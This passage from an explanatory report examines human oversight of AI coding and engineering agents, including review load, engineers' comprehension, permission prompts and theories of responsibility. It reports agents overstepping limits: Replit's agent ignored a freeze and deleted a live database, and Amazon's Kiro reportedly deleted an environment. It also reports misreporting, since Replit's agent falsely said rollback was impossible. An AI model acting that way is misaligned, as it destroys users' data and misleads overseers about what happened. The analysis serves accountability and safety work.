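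The missing comments led to no obvious decline in quality. The share of pull requests that undid earlier changes fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature soon after an AI-authored change. One interpretation is that much of the earlier review had been unnecessary and that the automated reviewers replaced it well enough. He et al. treat these results only as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, because their measures miss production incidents, untraced defects, and code that becomes harder to maintain. For example, the billing program could fail to print fax numbers for months without anyone reversing the change that caused it.

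They studied only one company, which had many new projects and unlimited budgets for AI tools, and they consider its productivity gains closer to an upper limit than an average. But reviewers elsewhere report similar pressure. For *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026) interviewed 24 developers at a large software company and surveyed 2,590 in July and August 2026. Three of the four authors work at Microsoft. Of the respondents who could compare the present with the time before AI-assisted coding, 60% said they now received changes that were too large more often, and 13% said less often. Similarly, 47% said they more often reviewed less thoroughly than they wanted, and 19% said less often. More than half (56%) found review more draining than before.

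Reviewers have also lost some of the signs they once used to decide how carefully to read. One interviewee said he used to review a reliable colleague's code less rigorously, but now has to treat every change as if an intern had written it. Among respondents, 49% said authors had become less able to answer questions about their own changes, while 26% said this problem had become less common.

Public code provides weaker evidence. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) reports that 61% of agent-written pull requests in popular GitHub projects had no recorded review, though a maintainer can read a change without recording a review. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports that in open-source AI projects, the share of pull requests reviewed by another person was typically 8.1 percentage points lower for AI-written changes than for others.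 The gap disappeared when the analysis weighted by contributor, which suggests that a few very prolific accounts caused most of it.

Using AI to review code is the obvious response to these volumes. In the survey by Newman and colleagues, 78% of respondents said it had improved the quality of their reviews and 68% said it had made them faster. Yet people who used it had no less difficulty keeping up than people who didn't, and slightly more on one measure. Developers with the most to review have the strongest reason to adopt these tools, so this doesn't show that the tools fail. But it does suggest that a company can't solve the problem just by buying an AI reviewer.

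### Understanding code that an agent wrote

An engineer who no longer writes the code may get worse at judging it. In *(Im)Paired Programming* (2026), Balepur, Baumler and colleagues tested this with 54 computer science students, who had up to 50 minutes to build a web page for a variant of tic-tac-toe. One group used an agent that edited their files directly. The other used a chatbot that gave only short, generic snippets, so they had to write or adapt the code themselves.

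The students then answered 12 questions about their own code, seeing only the snippets in the questions. Finally, everyone had 20 minutes to add features with only the chatbot to help. Nobody had told them about either test beforehand.

The agent group completed the first task faster and more accurately but understood much less of the result, a difference of more than 0.8 standard deviations. When the students had to extend their code, those who had used the agent did about as well as the others or slightly better, but this was because they started from better code. Among students whose first versions were equally good, those who had written their own did better.

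Within the agent group, students who accepted the agent's edits automatically tended to understand less. The link may not be causal, since students who were less interested in the task may have both accepted more edits and remembered less. The quality of a finished change is also a poor guide to its author's understanding, because novices using the agent submitted code as accurate as that of more skilled students but had lower comprehension scores.

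*Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026) reports a similar pattern among 55 students. Those who used AI scored higher on the programming tasks, but right afterwards only 48% could accurately recall a line of their code, compared with 85% of those who worked without AI. In a later test, 41% of the AI group couldn't recall any line, compared with 4% of the others.

Both experiments measured whether students understood and remembered code they had just produced. Neither shows that experienced engineers lose skills they already have, which researchers could establish only by following them for months or years. Balepur and colleagues cite other experiments in which AI tools built to complete tasks hindered people from learning new skills, but that is also different from losing existing ones. Bainbridge's prediction that unused skills fade is plausible for engineers who work through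 agents, but the two student experiments didn't test it.

Poor understanding of the code makes supervision harder even if engineers lose no skill. An engineer who wrote the export function herself may remember that a partner company expects a fixed number of fields. If an agent wrote it and she accepted the edit without reading it, she has no such memory to draw on when the next agent asks whether it can delete a field. Understanding matters most for code that an engineer will have to judge again later, and nobody needs to remember how a throwaway script works.

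### Checks that the evidence favours

A team that relies on permission prompts should reserve them for actions that could cause large losses. People in Anthropic's experiment missed most problems, and they caught fewer as prompts accumulated, which is a reason not to ask about routine commands. Rules, sandboxes and a classifier can handle most of those. Engineers can then focus on the few prompts that are worthwhile even when people miss most problems, such as the one for the production column.

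A person adds more when she has information that the automatic check lacked. Anthropic's testers saw only the command and caught few of the commands that the classifier had missed. A prompt for the migration could also show which projects the agent searched, how many rows contain a fax number, and whether a tested backup exists. The survey by Wu and colleagues offers some indirect support for this. Developers who inspected diffs, which show the lines that a change adds and removes, less often approved four risky types of action without close review. Diffs may have given them something concrete to check, or careful people may inspect more diffs. Wu and colleagues leave it to future experiments to test whether previewing an action's effects improves decisions.

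Engineers evidently engage with the agent's plans, so plans are a good place to correct its direction. Interrupting the agent also helps with steering, but the usage data don't support relying on it for commands that take effect immediately.

One experiment gives a reason for caution about having engineers write down in advance which consequences they won't accept. According to Salerno and colleagues, Yan had 113 people supervise a simulated day of agent actions in a study separate from the one on CLAUDE.md files. Policies the participants wrote themselves blocked less overreach than either approving each action or having a model review it. A human explicitly approved most of the overreach that occurred. Individual engineers may not foresee the relevant consequences, much as nobody in the database example thought of the invoices. This is a reason for a team to write its prohibitions together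 and test them, not to go back to approving every action.

He and colleagues recommend that companies plan code review capacity as deliberately as they plan output. A company would set targets for how many changes people review and how thoroughly, and decide in advance which changes can be merged without human review. The edited customer form might qualify, but the migration script would always need a reviewer who knows the billing program.

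The reviewers surveyed by Newman and colleagues said it helped most when their organisations supported review and gave it resources, and when authors and tools did more of the work before a change reached them. Newman and colleagues suggest, for example, that authors go through an AI review and fix the problems before asking a colleague to look. An author who has to explain her agent's change before submitting it will also have to understand it. The survey responses are opinions about what helped, not measured effects, but the practices reviewers favoured address the causes they complained about.

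None of these checks has to be sufficient on its own. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) describes oversight as a set of evolving practices that starts when developers configure the agent and plan its work, and continues as they verify the results.

A team can also measure how well its own prompts work. With the engineers' general consent, it could occasionally replace the text of a prompt with a dangerous command that never runs, as Anthropic did, and count how often they refuse it. The commands should resemble the mistakes the team fears, including ones that look routine. About 50 planted prompts, spread over many sessions, would be enough to tell whether the engineers catch roughly half of them or only one in seven.

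## Who is responsible when control is delegated

Suppose the agent drops the `fax_number` column, the billing program fails, and a log records that the engineer approved the command. Her manager asks who is responsible, which can mean at least four things.

| Sense | What it means | After the migration |
|---|---|---|
| Role duty | A task comes with someone's position | The engineer has to look after the systems her company assigned to her |
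| Answerability | Others may ask someone to explain an outcome | She has to say why she approved the command |
| Blame | Others may rightly resent or criticise someone | Her colleagues criticise her for approving it unread |
| Legal liability | The law can make someone pay compensation, or punish them | A customer claims the cost of the missing invoices from the company |

She can be responsible in one of these senses and not in another. If she is on call that night, she has a duty to get the billing program running again even if another team's agent broke it. If she asked the billing team about the column and they wrongly said they didn't use it, she is answerable for the migration but has a good explanation, so she doesn't deserve blame. If she approves a command unread and it happens to be harmless, she has been careless, but nobody has a loss to claim for. Her company may have to compensate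 customers even if none of its staff did anything wrong.

*The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) separates answerability from blame. Calling someone responsible can mean that she should be able to explain her intentions and beliefs, or that she is a fair target for resentment, gratitude, censure or praise. According to *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018), tort liability (for civil wrongs) and strict liability (which requires no fault) need only fairly simple causal control over events. Criminal responsibility usually also requires knowledge, intention, capacity and opportunity.

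### Matthias's responsibility gap

Matthias argued that some machines cause harm for which it would be unjust to hold anyone responsible. His argument has five premises:

1. A person is responsible for an outcome only if she had control over it, which means that she knew the relevant facts and could freely choose between suitable alternatives.
2. With an ordinary machine, somebody has that control. The manufacturer specifies what the machine will do, and an operator who follows the manual can predict its behaviour. The operator is therefore responsible for normal use and the manufacturer for defects.
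3. A machine that learns while in use can behave in ways that neither of them could have predicted.
4. Often nobody can supervise it either, because it has more information than its operator or acts too fast.
5. Society won't give such machines up, because simpler ones can't do the same work.

For an ordinary product, he gives the example of a candle. Someone who burns her house down while using it is responsible for the fire, but the manufacturer is responsible if the candle explodes. For a learning machine, he imagines a lift that adapts to the traffic in an office tower and leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, causing the executive to miss a meeting at considerable cost. The manufacturer couldn't have predicted this, because the lift had adjusted its own settings since it went into service.

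The third premise doesn't exactly fit coding agents, because their underlying models don't normally learn while they work. But an agent's actions depend on the files and error messages it finds, and nobody can read the model's internal numbers to find out what it will do next. The engineer had little more chance of predicting the staging change than the manufacturer had of predicting the half-hour wait.

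The fourth premise is weaker here than in Matthias's cases. He discusses a program that diagnoses lung cancer. He rejects the idea that an expert should confirm each result, because the program is meant for places that have no expert. A company that uses coding agents usually employs people who could check the work, though perhaps not all of it.

The first premise is the most doubtful, because it doesn't specify how much a person has to foresee. People blame a drunk driver for a crash even though she didn't know which car she would hit. In *From Determinism to Delegation*, a position paper on software engineering, Alenezi (2026) calculates that if each step of a task succeeds 95% of the time and the steps are independent, a 20-step task succeeds only about 36% of the time. An engineer who knows this can foresee that some step will probably fail, even if she can't predict which one.

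Matthias dismisses failure statistics because a good average doesn't rule out a particular error. He is right that knowing the failure rate doesn't mean the engineer made the error. But it does give her a reason to keep the production password from the agent, and others can blame her if she ignores that reason. In a footnote, he allows that the manufacturer might be responsible for selling the lifts in his example without proper warnings, but calls this "a different point". For coding agents, it is close to the main point, because most of the decisions anyone could be blamed for come before the agent starts work.

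Some harms would still be nobody's fault. The agent might do damage in a way nobody had seen before, even if the company had tested it, restricted its access and given the engineer time to read. Matthias accepts that ordinary accidents are like this. He blames no one if a technician on Earth loses a Mars vehicle in a sandstorm, and society bears the cost through taxes or insurance. He mostly treats moral and legal responsibility together, which makes the gap look wider than it is. Strict liability can make a company pay for an accident even if nobody deserves blame, and the company can still be answerable for having used the agent at all.

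### Responsibility for choosing to delegate

A common reply to Matthias is that people remain responsible because they chose to delegate. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give the example of someone who settles an important matter by tossing a coin. She knows that the result is random, so she remains responsible for the outcome.

*Asymmetric Communication* (Fenoglio, 2026) supports part of this reply with an argument from the philosophy of language. Fenoglio holds that a language model's outputs enter human conversations, but the model makes no commitments that others could hold it to, so accountability stays with people however capable the model becomes. If this is right, nobody can pass blame to the agent. But it doesn't follow that some person deserves the blame, since Matthias could accept Fenoglio's argument and still maintain that no human had enough control.

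Alenezi goes further and holds the engineer responsible for the outcome. Agents may do the first pass, but she is responsible for the final review and the intent behind the work, and as the agents gain autonomy, her responsibility lies increasingly in overseeing them. This is a reasonable way to assign duties, but it justifies blaming the engineer only if she had some say in what she was overseeing.

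Suppose the engineer's employer has told her to double her output and has installed a managed setting that starts every session in auto mode and disables the other modes. She never chose the level of autonomy, so the coin-tossing argument applies to whoever wrote the setting. She still chose how to word the task and whether to use the agent on a production database, and she could have told her manager that the setting worried her. How much blame she deserves depends on how free she was to do any of this. If engineers who objected in the past got bad performance reviews, she may deserve very little.

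Lee, Lee and Mutlu (2026), in *From Tool to Agent*, call such an arrangement "accountability-authority asymmetry", meaning that a worker remains accountable for outcomes although some or all of the authority over them has shifted to an AI system. They interviewed 16 people who used AI at work in healthcare, finance and management. The bankers among them had to explain an automated system's loan decisions to customers. None of the 16 was an engineer or used a coding agent, so the interviews can't show how common the problem is in engineering. But they do show that the person who works with an AI system may not have chosen its level of autonomy.

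The employer's managers might say that they only kept the supplier's default autonomy setting, and the supplier might say that its customers were free to change it. Each of them made a choice, but perhaps none of them both understood the risk and thought they were responsible for managing it.

### Two conditions for meaningful human control

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, philosophers at Delft University of Technology, studied this problem in autonomous weapons. Many governments and campaigners agreed that people should keep "meaningful human control" over the use of force, but few could say what that meant. A person in the loop isn't enough, since she might press a button by reflex when a light comes on. People can sometimes keep meaningful control without directly controlling the system at the moment of action, if they have set it up well enough beforehand.

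In John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of moral responsibility, a person is responsible for an action if the process that led to it responds to reasons and is the person's own. Someone acting out of a severe phobia fails the first requirement, and someone who has been brainwashed fails the second. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven adapted these requirements into two necessary conditions for control over a machine.

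**Tracking** means that the system responds to the relevant human reasons and to the facts that bear on them. The test is what the system would have done if those reasons or facts had been different. For example, one program told wolves from huskies almost perfectly, but did so by looking for snow in the background, so it would have called a husky in the snow a wolf. The agent in the database example made a similar mistake when it took the absence of `fax_number` from one project as a sign that nobody needed the column. That inference is often correct, but the agent would have dropped the column whether or not the billing program existed, so it wasn't tracking whether the column was needed.

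**Tracing** requires that at least one person involved in designing or using the system understands, or is in a position to understand, what the system can do and what effects it may have. The same person must also understand, or be in a position to understand, that others may rightly hold her to account for those effects. If a weapon's programmers know its limits but think its use is the commanders' business, while the commanders accept responsibility but overestimate the weapon, nobody meets both requirements and there is a responsibility gap.

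Tracing is meant both to identify who is to blame for harm and to ensure that someone is able and motivated to prevent it. Operators have a duty to check in advance whether a system will let them do what they ought to do, and designers have a duty to make that check feasible. An engineer who needs the agent to stop at the pull request should therefore check whether anything enforces that limit, and the supplier should make that easy.

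### Three ways the migration could have run

In each of the following cases, the agent searches one project, drops the production column and breaks the billing program. The cases differ in why the agent was able to go ahead.

| Why the agent could go ahead | Tracking | Tracing |
|---|---|---|
| The engineer turned off the production prompt | It followed her wishes but missed the billing team's need | Probably to her |
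| The harness removed the prompt after a run of good results | The same | To whoever wrote the rule, if they understood it and accepted responsibility for it |
| She wrote "stop at the pull request", and the agent carried on | It missed even her own instruction | To whoever gave it access to production, if they knew that the instruction enforced nothing |

An engineer who raises the agent's level of autonomy herself knows that she did so and can expect questions about it. She may wrongly believe that the agent searched every project in the company, but she was in a position to understand what it did because she could have read its list of searches. If "in a position to understand" is read strictly, hardly anyone meets that condition for what a language model may do, and tracing responsibility to a person almost always fails. A loose reading would include anybody with access to the documentation.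 A fair standard would be what the engineer could have found out in the time she had.

The second case can reproduce the gap between programmers and commanders. The administrator who wrote the rule knows that it removes prompts but assumes that engineers still watch production, while the engineer accepts responsibility for production but thinks she will still be prompted. This is another reason for a harness to propose any increase in autonomy and wait for consent, because the engineer then learns that the prompt will be removed. If she consents by habit, though, the requirement of tracing is met only formally.

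In the third case, no one chose the migration, but someone gave the agent the means to run it. Tracing the action to that person requires only that they foresaw the kind of thing the agent could do with a production password, not the exact command. If the agent had got around a properly enforced limit by a method its developer didn't know about, there might be nobody to trace the action to, which is the gap Matthias describes.

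The tracking column would differ for the staging change, which served the engineer's goal without regard for her colleagues' interest in the protection. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven leave open whose reasons a system should track, because they regard this as a moral question that depends on the setting. Two people can therefore accept both conditions and still disagree about whether the agent was under control. Meeting the conditions also doesn't guarantee good behaviour. A commander who knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon for an unlawful attack has meaningful control over it, which is why she is culpable.

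Later work by Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci, summarised in *An absurdist ethics of AI*, counts the organisation around an AI as part of the system that people must control. In the billing problem, an agent that can see only one project can't track the billing team's needs by itself, but a company can track them by sending every database migration to the teams that use the database.

### Moral crumple zones

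If tracing fails because nobody had enough control, people may still pick someone to blame. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) studied several well-known accidents with automated systems and the press coverage that followed, and found that responsibility can fall on a person who had little control over the system's actions. The term comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, but here the nearest human operator absorbs the blame and the technology keeps its reputation. Memex, the blog of an *Observer* columnist, lists as examples the operators at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, the pilots of a crashed Air France aircraft and the safety driver in an Uber self-driving car.

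A permission prompt could put an engineer in that position too. It records her approval, often without giving her the information she needed to disagree. *Human–machine coordination in mixed traffic as a problem of Meaningful Human Control* describes similar weaknesses in automated warfare, where the usual requirement is only that an operator be somewhere in the "kill chain", the sequence of steps leading to an attack. The operator has little time and incomplete information, and tends to accept what the machine presents. Engineers usually have more time at a prompt, but they also approve out of habit.

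Whether the approval prompt is a crumple zone depends on what the engineer could have done with it. If it showed a command to delete the whole customer database and she approved it in a second, she had a real chance to prevent the loss, and blaming her isn't a mistake. If it showed only the name of a migration script, was the 60th prompt of the day, and her company knew its engineers rarely caught anything after that many prompts, she had little real power to prevent the loss. Blaming her alone would then protect the people who designed the process. Most cases will fall between these two, and she may deserve some but not all of the blame.

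So the prompt itself isn't unfair, and removing it wouldn't necessarily help. A company could remove every prompt, declare engineers responsible for the outcome, and still blame an engineer when the agent broke something, even though she would have had even less control.

### Replit, July 2025

In July 2025 an AI agent from Replit, a company that lets people build software by describing it in ordinary language, deleted a live database belonging to SaaStr, a community for software businesses. According to SaaStr's account, the database held 1,206 records of executives and more than 1,196 company profiles. SaaStr's founder, Jason Lemkin, had ordered a freeze on changes and repeated it in eleven warnings in capital letters, but the agent made changes anyway. It then falsely stated that a rollback was impossible. LatestLY reproduces Lemkin's July 18 post reporting that the rollback had worked.

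SaaStr says the agent lied and tried to conceal what it had done, but also reports that the agent had no access to Replit's documentation on backups. A model that lacks information can produce a confident false answer without any attempt to deceive. The cause of the deletion is clearer. Replit confirmed in its announcement, which PulseAugur copied, that its apps had until then used a single database for development and live customer data. The agent could therefore reach live records during ordinary development work, and SaaStr found that Replit's design had no way to enforce a freeze.

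Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, wrote that the deletion was "unacceptable and should never be possible". He announced automatic separation of the two databases and a planning-only mode for the agent. According to NDTV, he also promised Lemkin a refund and a postmortem.

This incident can be explained without Matthias's gap. Nobody could have predicted the command, but it was easy to foresee that an agent with access to live data might destroy it. Lemkin recalled that the first rule his technology chief taught him was never to touch the production database. Replit knew how its databases worked, so it deserves much of the blame for leaving that risk in place. In his statement, Masad comes close to accepting this, but neither the statement nor the refund settles whether Replit was legally liable.

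SaaStr admits that it never considered that its preview and development databases might be the same one. Much as in the weapons example, the two requirements of tracing were split between different parties. Replit understood the system, while Lemkin knew that the records were his to protect but misunderstood what the agent could reach. The Stack was harsher on Lemkin, calling the affair a social media storm and criticising him for believing the agent about the rollback. That criticism is fair, since he could have tried the rollback first, but it applies only to the recovery, not to the deletion.

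Separating the databases improves tracking even though the agent's judgment stays the same. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven similarly suggest that self-driving cars that can't deal safely with cyclists could have their own lanes. Replit later introduced four levels of autonomy for users to choose from, ranging from carrying out a task list to "completely autonomous planning" (changelog entry *September 19, 2025*, 2025). These settings give users more say over how the agent works, but by themselves they would have done little for SaaStr, because an agent at the lowest level could still have damaged live data if its task list led it to a shared database.

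### Amazon's Kiro, December 2025

The second incident is harder to judge because the accounts conflict. In February 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, had been interrupted for 13 hours in mid-December after engineers let Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, make changes. The Standard's *Amazons cloud unit hit was hit by least two outages* repeats the report's central claim, that the agent decided to "delete and recreate the environment". TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools* attributes the information to four unnamed people. One of them said that the engineers had let the agent work without intervention and that such outages were "entirely foreseeable".

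Amazon replied that the cause was "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". It said the interruption was brief and affected one service, a tool that shows customers their cloud costs, in one of its 39 regions, and that no customer had enquired about it. It argued that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or by hand. It also said the newspaper's claim that a second event had affected AWS was entirely false.

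The two explanations of the December event are compatible, since the agent may have chosen to delete the environment and been able to do so because of an access setting. Amazon is right that a person with the same access could have deleted it, but its statement doesn't address the harder question of whether a person would have, or deny that Kiro chose to. Neither account is neutral, because Amazon has an interest in defending a product it sells and the newspaper's sources are anonymous.

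"User error" also doesn't specify which user made the error. The newspaper's text, reproduced as *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December*, quotes Amazon as saying the engineer had "broader permissions than expected". If an administrator had granted them, the engineer may not have known what the agent could do. She would still have had a duty to check, but calling the incident her error would go some way towards making her a moral crumple zone. If she had widened the permissions herself, "user error" would be a fair description. Amazon didn't name or publicly criticise an individual, and it responded by changing the process, both of which count against the crumple-zone reading.

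That remedy was mandatory peer review for access to production. The Decoder reports that the engineers hadn't needed the second person's approval that is normally required, and argues that adding this safeguard only afterwards is in tension with blaming user error. The two don't strictly contradict each other, since companies often add safeguards against human error. But Amazon could have required the review before December, so part of the responsibility was the employer's even if a user made the mistake.

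Amazon said that, by default, Kiro asks for authorisation before taking any action. So either someone approved the deletion or someone had changed the default, and these call for different judgements. Someone who approved the deletion may have seen a clear or vague warning. If someone had instead turned the prompts off, they had decided to delegate, and the main question is whether they knew how much access the agent had.

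### Dividing responsibility, and the records it needs

In both incidents, the useful question was what each person involved should have done. The table divides the work among four parties. Licensed engineers have further duties under professional rules and statutes.

| Party | Main duties | Would deserve blame for | Records that would show it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer of the agent and harness | Make limits enforceable, choose safe defaults, disclose known weaknesses | Leaving live data exposed by default, or changing a default without clear notice | Documentation, test results, history of versions and defaults |
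| Employer | Decide where agents may work, and give people time to check them | Setting output targets that leave no time for review, or ignoring earlier warnings | Policies, targets, staffing, past incident reports |
| Administrator | Give each agent only the access it needs | Granting access to production without checking what it covers | History of access roles and managed settings, with names and dates |
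| Engineer | Describe the task, check what she reasonably can, report problems | Turning off a check she knew to be important, or approving a plainly dangerous command | Her instructions, changes of mode, and the text and timing of each prompt |

One person or company can fill several rows. Amazon was both developer and employer in the Kiro incident, and Lemkin seems to have been employer, administrator and user at once. One party's fault also doesn't reduce another's. An engineer who approves an action without reading it is just as careless even if the administrator granted too much access. Compensation, by contrast, is one sum, and a court or contract has to set how much of it each party pays.

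In the database example, much of the blame is the engineer's if the history of settings shows that she switched off the production prompt an hour earlier, but most of it belongs to whoever wrote the rule if a rule removed the prompt overnight and nobody told her. The log of tool calls would show that the agent had searched only one project, and the full conversation would show whether she had told it to stop at the pull request. Investigators shouldn't rely on the agent's own explanation for any of this. SaaStr's own agent wrongly told the company that its data was gone for good.

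SaaStr concluded that platforms should record every AI decision, code change and deployment. Amazon has an internal procedure for reviewing errors, but according to TechRadar, AWS never published its report on the December event, so outsiders can't check which setting was wrong or who chose it. What a log includes also affects who gets blamed. If it records only that the engineer approved the migration at 4:52 p.m., she alone will seem responsible. If it also records what the prompt showed her, how many other prompts she had answered that day and who gave the agent the production password, her manager can judge how much control she actually had.

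## Agents in engineering that requires certification or professional sign-off

A company can often restore a lost database column from a backup, but it can't roll back a bridge or an engine part already in service. Errors in physical products may also take longer to appear. A faulty billing program fails the next time somebody prints an invoice, whereas a part designed for slightly lower loads than it actually bears may pass its tests and crack years later. A chip company may discover a design error only when the first chips come back from the factory, and then has to pay for another production run and wait months for it.

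Most of an agent's work is easy to undo until the company releases a design for manufacture, because the engineer can delete any load table, simulation model or drawing the agent produces. The harm comes when someone builds from a wrong file, so checks that find the error before release help more than permission prompts before individual commands.

Somebody has to vouch for the design. A civil engineer seals the drawings for a bridge under a personal licence. An aircraft manufacturer has to show an aviation authority that its parts meet airworthiness rules, and its engineers check and approve each other's analyses. Chip designers run a set of final checks, called signoff, before manufacture, though most chips need no government certificate.

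### An agent between the engineer and trusted tools

*DUCTILE* (Pradas Gómez, Brahma and Isaksson, 2026) tested an agent on this kind of work at GKN Aerospace in Sweden, which makes jet engine components. The study came from Chalmers University of Technology, and its first author also works at GKN. In the test case, a neighbouring component had changed, so the engineers had to recheck the strength of a structure at the back of the engine under new loads. The structure's shape and the analysis method stayed the same.

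The engine's manufacturer supplies the loads, and the new delivery differed from the previous one in four ways:

| What changed | Effect on an ordinary script |
|---|---|
| The file was in YAML format, not JSON | The script can't read it |
| The values were in imperial units, not metric | It gives wrong results without any warning |
| Points on the model were named "left" and "right", not "port" and "starboard" | The simulation fails at a later step |
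| The manufacturer asked for forces in one direction to be multiplied by 1.04 | It gives wrong results without any warning |

The agent chooses how to get from the documents to a result. It reads the task description and the company's written procedure, inspects the files, plans the steps, and writes a short program that prepares the loads and calls the company's tools. These tools, which the company has already verified, do the engineering calculations. The engineer sets the goal, supervises the work, and signs off on the output.

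This division keeps the language model from estimating stresses itself, but the tools can still receive bad input. The agent still determines which units the file uses and whether the correction applies. If it treated pounds-force as newtons, the forces would be too low by a factor of about 4.4, and an experienced engineer would probably notice. If it omitted the correction, the forces in one direction would be only about 4% too low. A verified solver would then calculate precise stresses for the wrong loads, and nothing about the results would look odd.

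Two GKN engineers did the load-preparation step with the agent. The first, who was used to agents, asked for a plan, and the agent listed all four differences in a seven-step proposal. The engineer approved it, left the agent to work, and inspected the script and output files at the end. The second, who was new to agents, requested one step at a time and checked each result before continuing. Both got the same correct files.

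The two engineers worked with different levels of autonomy, but both had a chance to learn about the 4% correction from something other than the final numbers. The plan gave the first engineer that chance before any calculations were run. Because the study had only two participants and the agent made no mistakes, it can't show which style helps engineers catch more of them.

### What ten correct runs establish

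Pradas Gómez and colleagues also ran a longer version of the task ten times with no engineer involved. The agent prepared the loads, built the simulation model and ran it through a mock connection to the company's computing cluster. A company expert found all ten results correct. In another version, they instructed the agent to stop and report if the inputs didn't match the written procedure. It did so in all ten runs, before calling the loads tool. This one change to the request was enough to lower the agent's autonomy, but it relied on the agent following the instruction because the harness didn't enforce it.

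The study sets the number of runs with a method adapted from how aerospace companies qualify materials. It uses the calculation behind the 3/*n* rule for records with no failures, but expresses the result as the lowest success rate that a series of passes supports.

| Passes in a row | Reliability they support, with 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 5 | At least 50% |
| 10 | At least 74% |
| 29 | At least 90% |
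| 299 | At least 99% |

Pradas Gómez and colleagues recommend at least ten runs before deployment, and more for critical tasks or more autonomous agents. Ten is a low minimum for a strength analysis, since an agent that passes all ten could still have a failure rate of about one in four. The minimum is easier to defend if an engineer checks every result, as they intend. The ten runs also repeated one case with the same four differences, so they provide little evidence of how the agent would handle a fifth difference. Any change to the model, instructions, tools or documents requires running the tests again.

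The agent also got its perfect score after the researchers had fixed several problems. During development, it fetched a wrong document because of a faulty tool description, and it encountered two company documents that contradicted each other. Smaller Claude models made reasoning errors that went away only when the researchers switched to larger ones, ending with Claude Opus 4.6. The team also had to write down steps that experienced engineers had always carried out from memory, because an agent can't follow a check that nobody has recorded. If such a check stays unwritten, an engineer who relies on the agent may stop making it.

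A second language model graded the ten runs and agreed with the expert every time. But all the runs were correct, so a grader that approved everything would have agreed too. Pradas Gómez and colleagues admit that once a reviewing agent had approved a result, they were more tempted to accept it, and they read the conclusion before examining the steps. They suggest planting errors in the agent's answers, much as airport security systems insert fake weapons into X-ray images to keep screeners alert, but they haven't tested this.

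### Compulsory inspection of material models

A simulation also depends on a constitutive model, the mathematical description of how a material deforms under load. An error in this model can affect every part that engineers analyse with it. In *LLM-Driven Design of Physics-Constrained Constitutive Models* (Tacke, Busch and colleagues, 2026), an agent called the Creator wrote such models for rubber, brain tissue and pig skin. A second agent, the Inspector, read the code and judged whether it obeyed nine physical constraints. For example, the material must not create energy when stretched and released, and rotating the whole specimen must not change its stored energy.

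The researchers then tested the models numerically over a wide range of deformations. The table gives the share of exported models that passed every test.

| | Creator alone | With Inspector | With Inspector that could run the tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 90% | 95% | 93% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 47% | 60% | 83% |

Even Opus produced a physically invalid model in about one in ten unchecked attempts. Tacke and colleagues conclude that the Creator can't safely decide whether its work needs inspection, so their harness sends every working model to the Inspector. They might let the Creator request inspections if future AI models can judge their own reliability.

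The results are stronger evidence for compulsory checking than for this particular checker. Each percentage covers about 120 models (three from each of ten runs on four datasets), so the improvement for Opus is about six models and could be chance. The researchers tested a sample of the models that the Opus Inspector had rejected without running the numerical tests, and 97% were valid. That Inspector evidently caught few invalid models, although the revisions it required may have helped in other ways. The gain for Kimi was larger, especially when its Inspector could run the tests.

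The Inspector was instructed to use those tests only when it was uncertain. Opus mostly followed these instructions, but in a few cases it was confidently wrong and ran no test. Tacke and colleagues restricted the tests to measure what the language models understood. A company has no reason to do so and should run the tests on every model. A failed test proves a model is invalid, but a pass means only that the test found no violation among the deformations it tried.

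A valid model can still be inaccurate. The best valid model that the Opus pair produced for brain tissue had an R² of only 0.45 in tension (1 would be a perfect fit). The Inspector was also an AI, and it added about 25 cents to the cost of each run. Somebody who understands the material still has to decide whether a valid model is good enough for a particular product.

Some software can prove that a design has a property, whereas tests check only some cases. In *From Natural Language to Certified H-infinity Controllers* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025), agents translated requests such as "settle within three seconds" into a mathematical problem. A solver then calculated a controller, the rule a machine uses to correct its own motion, with a guaranteed limit on the effect of disturbances. The system found a stable controller for all 14 benchmark problems, compared with 57% for a single attempt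 with the solver.

"Certified" here means that the solver has issued a mathematical guarantee, not that a regulator has approved anything. The guarantee applies to the equations that describe the machine, and those equations may be wrong. One of the agents can also relax the requirements when the solver can't meet them. The certificate may then be correct for a weaker requirement than the engineer requested, so she should have to approve any such change.

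### Synopsys's five levels for chip design

Synopsys sells software for designing and checking chips. In *How AgentEngineer™ Technology Will Transform Engineering Workflows*, its chief executive, Ghazi (2025), sets out a plan with five levels of agent, which he compares to the levels of driver assistance in cars. The table pairs each level above the first with the evidence of deployment that comes closest to it.

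| Level | What the agents do | Evidence of deployment |
|---|---|---|
| L2 | Single agents carry out individual steps | Fujitsu reported gains of 10–30% in generating circuit code, though not as an L2 result |
| L3 | Several agents carry out complex actions | No separate figures |
| L4 | Agents adjust the whole workflow and learn as they work | A demonstration in March 2026, with some customers trying it |
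| L5 | Agents make decisions autonomously | Demonstrations in July 2026 and more than 50 customer engagements by September, but no named customer in production |

The March workflow turned a written specification into circuit code, wrote tests for the code, and reran them until the design met its targets. Synopsys (2026) claimed the workflow already doubled customers' productivity, with gains of up to five times in some cases. In July, Synopsys (2026) demonstrated what it called fully autonomous verification and claimed it was up to 50 times faster. A day later, Synopsys (2026) announced further workflows that AMD was using and other companies could evaluate.

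Tom's Hardware's *Synopsys debuts Autopilot platform for developing chips autonomously using AI* reports that Synopsys measured the 50-fold gain against its own verification process without the agents. The company planned to make the agents generally available by the end of 2026. DSO.ai, a narrower AI design tool it introduced in 2020, had already contributed to more than 100 chip designs sent to manufacture. The record for the agents Synopsys calls L5 so far consists mainly of demonstrations and trials.

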